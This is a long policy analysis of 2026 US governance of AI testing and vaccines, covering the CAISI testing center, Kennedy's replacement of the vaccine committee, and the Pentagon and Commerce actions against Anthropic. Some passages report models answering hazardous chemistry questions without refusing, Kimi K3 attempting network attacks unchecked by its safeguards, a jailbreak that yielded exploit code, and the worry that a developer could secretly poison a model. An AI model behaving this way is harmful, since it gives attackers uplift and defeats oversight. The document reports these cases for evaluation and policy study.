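His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In the April statement that Mitchell quotes, the Commerce Department called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but didn't suggest that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks.

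It still hadn't found one by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Federal law limits how long an acting official may fill a post that requires Senate confirmation, but the center director's post doesn't require it, so Raman can keep doing both jobs indefinitely.

The vacancy could be due to incompetence as easily as design. People who know how to test frontier models can earn far more at an AI company, and the treatment of Burns and Fall probably made the job less attractive. Freeman and Jacobs argue that the effect on an agency may be similar either way. An acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to fight for the center's budget or resist an instruction from the White House.

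### Staff and money

There is less evidence on staff and money. The Associated Press describes the center as tiny and says that people have left, but gives no numbers. It puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. Congress set aside the same $10 million in 2024, so the administration seems not to have cut the funding or raised it to match the center's growing workload. Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a long list of tasks, and several more companies have since agreed to hand over models. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

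An underfunded agency relies on outsiders, which can bring back the problem of industry capture. The center has a research agreement, announced in February 2025, with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. The first product, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

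Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. More worryingly, the researchers found that models were no more likely to refuse when a question carried high risk and little benefit. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

That work is useful, and the government chose the subject. Scale also keeps the questions private so that companies can't train their models on them. However, Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, while leaving policy decisions to officials. If the center accepts, it will need enough expert staff to judge whether tests from a company partly owned by Meta are fair to other AI developers.

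### The halt in publication

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, reports that CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

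The instruction came as officials worried that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed public account of what a model can do might help an attacker choose one, and the June order relies on classified tests. This is a good reason to withhold some details but a weaker one to withhold whole reports, because the center could leave out anything an attacker might use and still tell the public whether a model's safeguards had worked.

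One objection came from a Republican senator, Ted Budd of North Carolina. In a letter published by his office (2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd accepted the need to protect infrastructure and wanted the center to work with the National Security Agency. But he argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its public reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, is harsher. It argues that the gutting of agencies and the administration's contradictory impulses undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI.

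The halt was not complete. On July 23 the center and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In one, the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control on 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 on none. In the other, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

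The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers noted that this finding was limited because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker. The report came out a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. This timing was useful because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them, so nobody can recall the model.

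Given the Kimi K3 report, the Associated Press's claim in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was too strong. The AP also said that Congress had begun asking in August why the center had stopped. In late November the center published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

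The public can't see how American models did in the center's tests. The center's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi concern Chinese companies, and the text of the Kimi K3 report mentions American models only as an unnamed comparison group. The government has published no reports on its 2026 reviews of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The institute published its findings on American models in 2024, so the center has become more secretive in this respect under Trump. Most Americans who use AI at work use models from these three companies, and they have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

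### Closer to the White House

Around April 2026, near the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

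An unnamed White House official attributed the move to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. The events of the spring make this plausible. If the Post was right, Commerce had chosen a director whom the White House would not accept. Some officials also thought the June order gave a new group of agencies work that CAISI was already doing. A center close to the people who make decisions on AI might get their attention sooner, and supporters of the change told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

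There is also a democratic argument for having the president's staff supervise the center directly. Test results can help decide whether a company may export a model or win a contract, and voters can punish a president who handles those results badly, but not a NIST scientist who does. Critics of the 2024 institute complained that unelected researchers with unusual beliefs were setting the government's priorities, and direct supervision answers that complaint.

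Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials might soften or withhold findings to please the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result. But if an official did soften a report on an American model, nobody outside the government could compare it with the original, because the center publishes neither. The government also runs its own crash tests on cars, but it publishes those results, so a manufacturer or a safety group can challenge them.

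An administration in a dispute with an AI company could also ask the center to test that company's models harder than its competitors', or to leak an unflattering result. A published method applied to every developer would make this easier to detect, which is one reason the draft guide on uplift may be important.

On the evidence so far, "capture by opponents" fits early 2025 better than 2026. The officials who took over the institute had little sympathy for its original purpose, and they renamed it and narrowed its mission. After Mythos, the administration wanted more testing, but it has since kept the center small, without a permanent head, and mostly silent about American models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to put the center into law. Until Congress passes such a law,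 a president who sees no value in testing could end the center's work by not replacing the people who leave.

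## The US vaccine advisory committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, founded in 1964, is a panel of outside experts that recommends to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which vaccines Americans should get and when. Congress has written the committee into several federal laws, which is more than it has done for the AI testing center. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements who changed several of the committee's recommendations. This is the most complete recent American example of an institution being captured by its opponents, although Kennedy said he was rescuing the committee from capture by industry.

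### The dismissals

The health secretary appoints the committee's members, and no statute protects them from removal, so Kennedy didn't need a reason to dismiss them. He justified the dismissals in a Wall Street Journal article on June 9, 2025, writing that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that only a clean sweep would restore public trust in vaccines. His department also complained that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, which would have kept Trump from appointing a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause that kind of delay, but they protect a committee only if nobody can fire its members early.

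The rules on who may join are stricter. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires such panels to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and the work they have to do. The committee's charter calls for expertise in vaccines or immunization. Under a separate plan, the department advertises widely, collects references and conflict-of-interest forms, and has a steering committee review the applicants. This process used to take about two years. Kennedy announced his first new members two days after the dismissals. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Brian Murphy (2026), the federal judge who later heard the case, found that the whole search took less than four months even on the most generous view.

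This haste weakens Kennedy's first reason, because a secretary worried about conflicts of interest would presumably screen the replacements at least as carefully as their predecessors. A better argument for bringing in outsiders is that vaccine specialists may share assumptions that a cardiologist or a statistician would question. Critics of the AI Safety Institute said the same of its researchers. The government's lawyers argued along these lines when they told Murphy that the new members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

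### What changed in the recommendations

Most of the changes moved vaccines from one category to another. When the CDC recommends a vaccine as routine, a doctor's default is to give it. Under "shared clinical decision-making" there is no default, and the doctor decides case by case with the patient or parent.

- In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The CDC dropped the recommendation for pregnant women but only moved the children's vaccine to shared decision-making.
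- In June the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
- In September it moved COVID vaccines to shared decision-making for adults and children. It also recommended against the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four, according to Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*.
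- In December it voted 8–3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination to individual decisions for babies whose mothers test negative, including the dose at birth.
- In January 2026 Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's acting director, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11.

The January change was the largest, and O'Neill made it without the committee. In December, President Trump had told the health department to align the childhood schedule with those of other developed countries. O'Neill relied on advice from the heads of three other health agencies and talks with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. The only explanation Murphy found in the record for bypassing the committee was the president's memorandum. Even a sympathetic committee has to review evidence and vote in public, and an administration in a hurry may not want to wait.

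### Laws that defer to the committee

These recommendations matter because several federal statutes tie coverage to them (Georgetown CCF, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026).

| Law or program | What it requires | Which vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Private insurers pay the full cost | Those with a committee recommendation "in effect" |
| Medicaid | State programs for people on low incomes provide them | Approved vaccines that the committee recommends |
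| Veterans' health care | The government provides them | Those on the committee's adult schedule |
| Vaccines for Children | The health secretary buys them for the states | Those on the committee's list |

Recommendations also affect liability. A federal program compensates people injured by certain vaccines and shields those who give them from most lawsuits, but it covers only the kinds of vaccine that the CDC recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned on social media that recommendations departing from the CDC's were "not shielded from liability". When his lawyers later argued that the CDC's schedule was advice with no legal effect, Murphy cited this warning against them.

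Congress had a good reason to write the laws this way, since it can't pass a new statute each time a company invents a vaccine, and a list fixed in law would soon be out of date. But by deferring to one committee in so many laws, Congress let a change of members alter what insurers, states and federal agencies owed people, without a vote on any of those laws.

For private insurance, the CDC director must also adopt a recommendation before it takes effect. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, the government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), rely on this requirement to argue that the committee is merely advisory. The requirement offers little protection if the same administration chooses both the director and the committee.

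The immediate effect on coverage was smaller than these laws might suggest. A vaccine under shared decision-making still counts as recommended, and in January 2026 the health department promised that insurers and federal programs would keep covering every vaccine on the old schedule. The duty to pay for a vaccine could end if the committee stopped recommending it altogether.

### The lawsuit

The Academy and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over the COVID directive, and later expanded the suit to challenge the new appointments, the votes and the shortened schedule. On March 16, 2026, Judge Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. He left the COVID directive in place because it wasn't clear that he could review it.

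In the dispute over the vaccine schedule, the laws that had extended the effects of Kennedy's appointments worked against him. Murphy reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to name the committee so often if the CDC could ignore it. The government argued that the secretary's general power to "assist" and "advise" the states gave him complete discretion over the schedule. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of sponsoring "measles lunches" so that people would catch the disease, the government's lawyer said no. If a law gives one official wide discretion over AI, a future administration will probably argue that courts cannot review how the official uses it.

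Murphy reviewed each of the 15 members' qualifications. He found no evidence of relevant vaccine expertise for six of them, including a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon, and too little for three more. He counted the remaining six as qualified, but for the two newest members this was an assumption. He acknowledged that many of the others were experts in their own fields.

Some critics attacked the judge. *Murphy's Law* (Turley, 2026) pointed out that the Supreme Court had twice rebuked Murphy over immigration rulings, but this doesn't answer his reasoning about vaccines. Chief Judge David Barron raised a more serious objection when the appeals court in Boston heard the case on October 6. He said Murphy hadn't explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The government appealed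 only the block on the appointees, so a win would restore the members but not their votes or the January schedule. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Murphy's order did not bring back the 17 dismissed members, and the committee has been unable to meet since. The government blames the order, arguing that a court might block any new members too. But Murphy expressly declined to assume that the department couldn't assemble a lawful committee, and the department could have tried to appoint a more qualified one.

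The harm from leaving the committee empty is growing. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, reported in September that regulators had approved a promising flu vaccine for older adults while the CDC's recommendations had stalled. Rochelle Walensky, who led the CDC under Biden, told a conference that the committee also couldn't consider an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak or update coverage under Vaccines for Children. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quotes her; its publisher, the Infectious Diseases Society of America, is one of the groups that sued. A committee that can't make new recommendations may serve opponents of vaccines nearly as well as one they control.

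Kennedy may also find it easier to defend his next appointments. Murphy relied partly on the committee's charter and its plan for balanced membership, both of which the executive branch writes. In December 2025, the executive branch dropped the regulation that required advisory committees to have such plans. IDSA Reporter says a new charter in June 2026 narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and emphasized other ways to prevent disease. *CDC vaccine advisory panel revises charter, broadens membership criteria and review scope* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that the charter also broadened the criteria for membership. The next people to sue may have little to rely on beyond the words "fairly balanced" in the 1972 statute.

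### Doctors, states and insurers

The lawsuit took eight months to produce an order, and medical societies acted before then. The Academy's August 2025 schedule gave pediatricians an alternative to the CDC's, and other societies published their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace the committee.

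States had more power to change the rules. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and a group of northeastern states formed a similar one. California also changed its laws to use the committee's recommendations as of January 1, 2025 as a baseline, which the state health department can update. However, state insurance law doesn't apply to the many large employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and the Vaccines for Children program buys from the federal list.

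Insurers helped fill the first of these gaps. Their trade association, AHIP, announced in September 2025 that its members would keep paying in full for every vaccine the committee had recommended as of that month. The pledge was voluntary and ran only to the end of 2026. Insurers had a financial reason to make it, since vaccination usually costs them less than treatment.

California's change suggests that laws that defer to a single body could be improved by naming a second. Suppose opponents of vaccines have an independent 20 percent chance of gaining control of each body. If the law covers any vaccine that either body recommends, opponents must control both to end coverage, so their chance of doing so falls from 20 percent to 4 percent. But a company selling a poor vaccine now needs to win over only one. If it also has a 20 percent chance with each, its chance of success rises from 20 percent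 to 36 percent. If the law instead required both bodies to recommend a vaccine, the opponents' chance would be 36 percent and the company's 4 percent. Legislators would still have to choose between guarding against industry and guarding against opponents, but they could do so without deciding who can fire whom.

It is hard to tell how much these changes have affected vaccination. In the CDC's surveys, measles vaccination among kindergartners fell from about 95 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, before Kennedy replaced the committee. The shortened schedule was in force for only ten weeks. Murphy accepted evidence of a substantial risk to public health, and noted that the government had made little effort to contest it. But he based his order on financial harm, and called even that a close question. Doctors had spent unpaid time discussing vaccines that used to be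 routine, and their organizations had spent money advising them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Doctors could resist the new committee because they didn't depend on the government for evidence. Researchers have published decades of trials and safety studies on the vaccines in dispute, and thousands of specialists outside government can read them. One outside group, the Vaccine Integrity Project, publishes its search methods so others can check how it reached its conclusions.

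Hardly anyone outside the developer could independently evaluate an unreleased frontier model, because the developer holds the model and most of the test results and decides who may examine them. If a new president replaced the members of an AI safety board with people who opposed testing, the dismissed members could publish their objections, but they could not publish a rival evaluation unless a company gave them access. AI also has no equivalent of the family doctor, who can read two conflicting vaccine schedules and tell a patient which one to follow.

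Old evidence about vaccines also stays useful. When Murphy suspended the January schedule, the previous one came back into force, and most of it was still good advice. If a board stopped testing frontier AI models, its existing reports would cover models that companies were about to replace. The effect of disabling the board would depend on what the law required when it couldn't act. If companies could release a model unless the board objected, an empty board would end oversight. If they needed its approval first, an empty board would block every release, and a president could use that to pressure the companies.

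## Two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 federal officials restricted a frontier AI developer without using a safety board or a new law. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in late February and early March, and in June the Commerce Department restricted who could use the company's newest models. The agencies cited laws that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government systems and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's action, and Commerce withdrew its restrictions after 18 days.

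### The contract dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms, and by January 2026 they allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. For most of that time the Pentagon did not object. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

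In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

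Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that no supplier would ever "hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. There is a good democratic argument for this position. Voters choose the president who commands the military and the Congress that limits surveillance, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. A commander might also find during an operation that a contract forbids something the law allows. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception.

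This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military needs it.

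Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Michael's four-page risk memo supporting the designation is dated March 2, and Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

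### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, originally part of the defense authorization law for 2011, covers the military's national security systems. It addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, lists similar acts, ending with "otherwise manipulate". Anna Hickey of Lawfare notes that a company has 60 days to file a challenge under the 2018 law. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear such a challenge, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

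In San Francisco, Lin issued an injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and kept to them. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

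The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic showed that it had no way to access an installed model. The government then argued that the company might secretly poison a future version, although the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

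Hegseth had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. He told Congress that milder measures would not work but didn't discuss any, though the statute required him to. The Pentagon's regulations call for its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. Her evidence included Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance" and the memo's statement that the risk rose as Anthropic became more hostile in the press.

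The Pentagon's better argument is that if nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answers, the buyer has to trust its maker to some extent, and that testing could miss a deliberately hidden flaw. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges seemed to accept this at a hearing in May. Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same argument could be made about every frontier model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

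On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

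The judges disagreed largely about the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took it to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires no bad motive. The risk could therefore come from "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. These quotations come from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which warns that the ruling exposes suppliers to punishment for ordinary licensing terms. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

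Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "sabotage" and "maliciously" come just before "manipulate" in the list. The majority can reply that the older statute used the narrower word "subvert" and Congress chose a broader one in 2018.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now. Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban and the Section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion in place. In April, MeriTalk described the effect as barring contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

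On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

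Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's help. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### The letter of June 12

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version open to the public. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Ten days earlier Trump had signed an order on frontier models that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Brennan Center points out that the letter arrived before agencies could have set up the classified tests the order called for.

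Export controls usually work through public rules. In an "is informed" letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, instead privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The company has no chance to comment first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often as a first step toward a public rule, but the breadth of the Anthropic letter is unprecedented.

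The letter cited two provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

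The regulation is a poor match for Lutnick's order because it concerns a short list of countries, while his letter covered all foreign citizens except lawful permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models served. The statute is a better match because a frontier model is plausibly an emerging technology. But it authorizes controls on exports and other transfers, and nothing in it states that using a model is an export or transfer.

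Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. It said it could not block only foreign users at short notice. The letter also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, and even Anthropic's foreign employees needed a license. An internet address may show roughly where a user is, but not the user's citizenship.

The government did not publicly explain its concern at the time. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports that an American company had alerted senior officials to a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly let a user get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. An independent auditor with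 access to the models might have settled the dispute, but the public had only the two accounts.

If the report was accurate, officials had good reason to act fast. But a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak and a foreign spy could borrow an American's account. Anthropic's complete shutdown probably did more to contain the danger than the letter's terms would have.

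Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had no such exemption. On June 30 Commerce ended the restrictions on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

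### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's theory has to cover both sending technology out of the country and "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology to a foreign national inside the United States and the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

Suppose a Canadian student in Boston asks Fable 5 to find the error in a program. The model runs on a server, and the student receives only text, not the model's weights or source code. If Anthropic had emailed the student the weights, there would be a fairly strong case for calling that a release of technology. It is much harder to say what Anthropic has released by answering the question.

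Commerce's past positions favor Anthropic. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In 2016, BIS also said that "potential access" to technology is not a release. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's statements, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

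The government's most obvious reply is that a developer can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this practice, called distillation, so it can hardly claim that nothing of value passes to its users.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The regulations don't count the release of object code, the form of a program that computers run, as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The comparison helps but isn't decisive, because distillation may be a more practical way to copy a valuable product than working back from object code. Still, that risk would justify limiting bulk use better than it would justify barring a student from asking one question.

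The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests a more promising theory, which treats some answers as technology in their own right. Export rules already restrict information needed to develop certain items. If Fable 5 gave such information to a foreign user, the information would plainly have reached that user, and the theory would not depend on whether Anthropic had released the model. But this theory would support controls only on particular answers, while Lutnick's letter required a license for the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that they helped to produce.

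Commerce might have had a more straightforward option if the Trump administration had kept one of Biden's rules. In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department added model weights to its list of controlled items in a rule that also capped chip exports to many countries. Trump's officials abandoned the rule that May, saying it stifled innovation. The rule covered weights but not the use of a model over the internet, so Commerce would still have needed a new argument to restrict users' access.

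The theory therefore looks weak for ordinary use by ordinary foreigners. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to strike down the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted from the court, and no court appears to have ruled on the question by early December. A court can continue with a case after the government backs down if officials could easily repeat what they did. Lin relied on that principle in the Pentagon case, but a customer that has its service back has less reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

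### What depended on the officials

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Defense Secretary | Defense Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Main target | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Claude in Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | Use of two models by foreign nationals |
| Who could review it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit | A federal district court, on narrow grounds |
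| How quickly | Injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued | Request for a pause refused after 30 days; ruling after 200 | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

The Pentagon case is unusually good evidence that the officeholder matters, because so little else changed. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in its terms since 2024, and neither statute was new. The Biden administration accepted the restrictions, and so did Trump's Pentagon when it made the $200 million agreement in July 2025. Then Hegseth insisted on "any lawful use" and treated the restrictions as a reason to exclude the company. Another secretary who shared his view of the restrictions might have let the contract end instead.

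The statutes gave Hegseth considerable discretion. Section 3252 requires consultation, written findings and a report to Congress, but these safeguards worked only because a judge was willing to look beyond the standard phrases in his letters. Section 4713 normally requires that a company get notice and a chance to respond, but an official can skip both in urgent cases. The Commerce Department had even more discretion, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger usually has to show instead that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

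The result also depended on the judges, though not strictly along party lines. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

Lin's ruling offers less protection than it seems to, because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons publicly. A president who quietly told agencies to buy from other companies would leave much less evidence of retaliation. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products, finding that the company had not proved it. She observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott just by declining to give work to contractors who ignored it.

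Even a fast court can rule too late to keep a company from losing customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the Pentagon's action, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The June letter ended after 18 days, before any judge could help, but that is a long time to lose a product that competitors may overtake within months.

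Neither department treated competing companies equally. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater" and that officials disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Amodei is not neutral, since he runs a competitor and has a grievance. But the government admitted that Claude was no riskier than other models, so it has little besides Anthropic's attitude to explain the difference in treatment.

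In June the difference was smaller. On the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, another developer said it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. Both companies were limiting their newest models to partners known to officials, Anthropic under a legal order and the other developer by agreement. The other developer may have had its own reasons for caution, but it had also just seen Commerce use a legal order against Anthropic.

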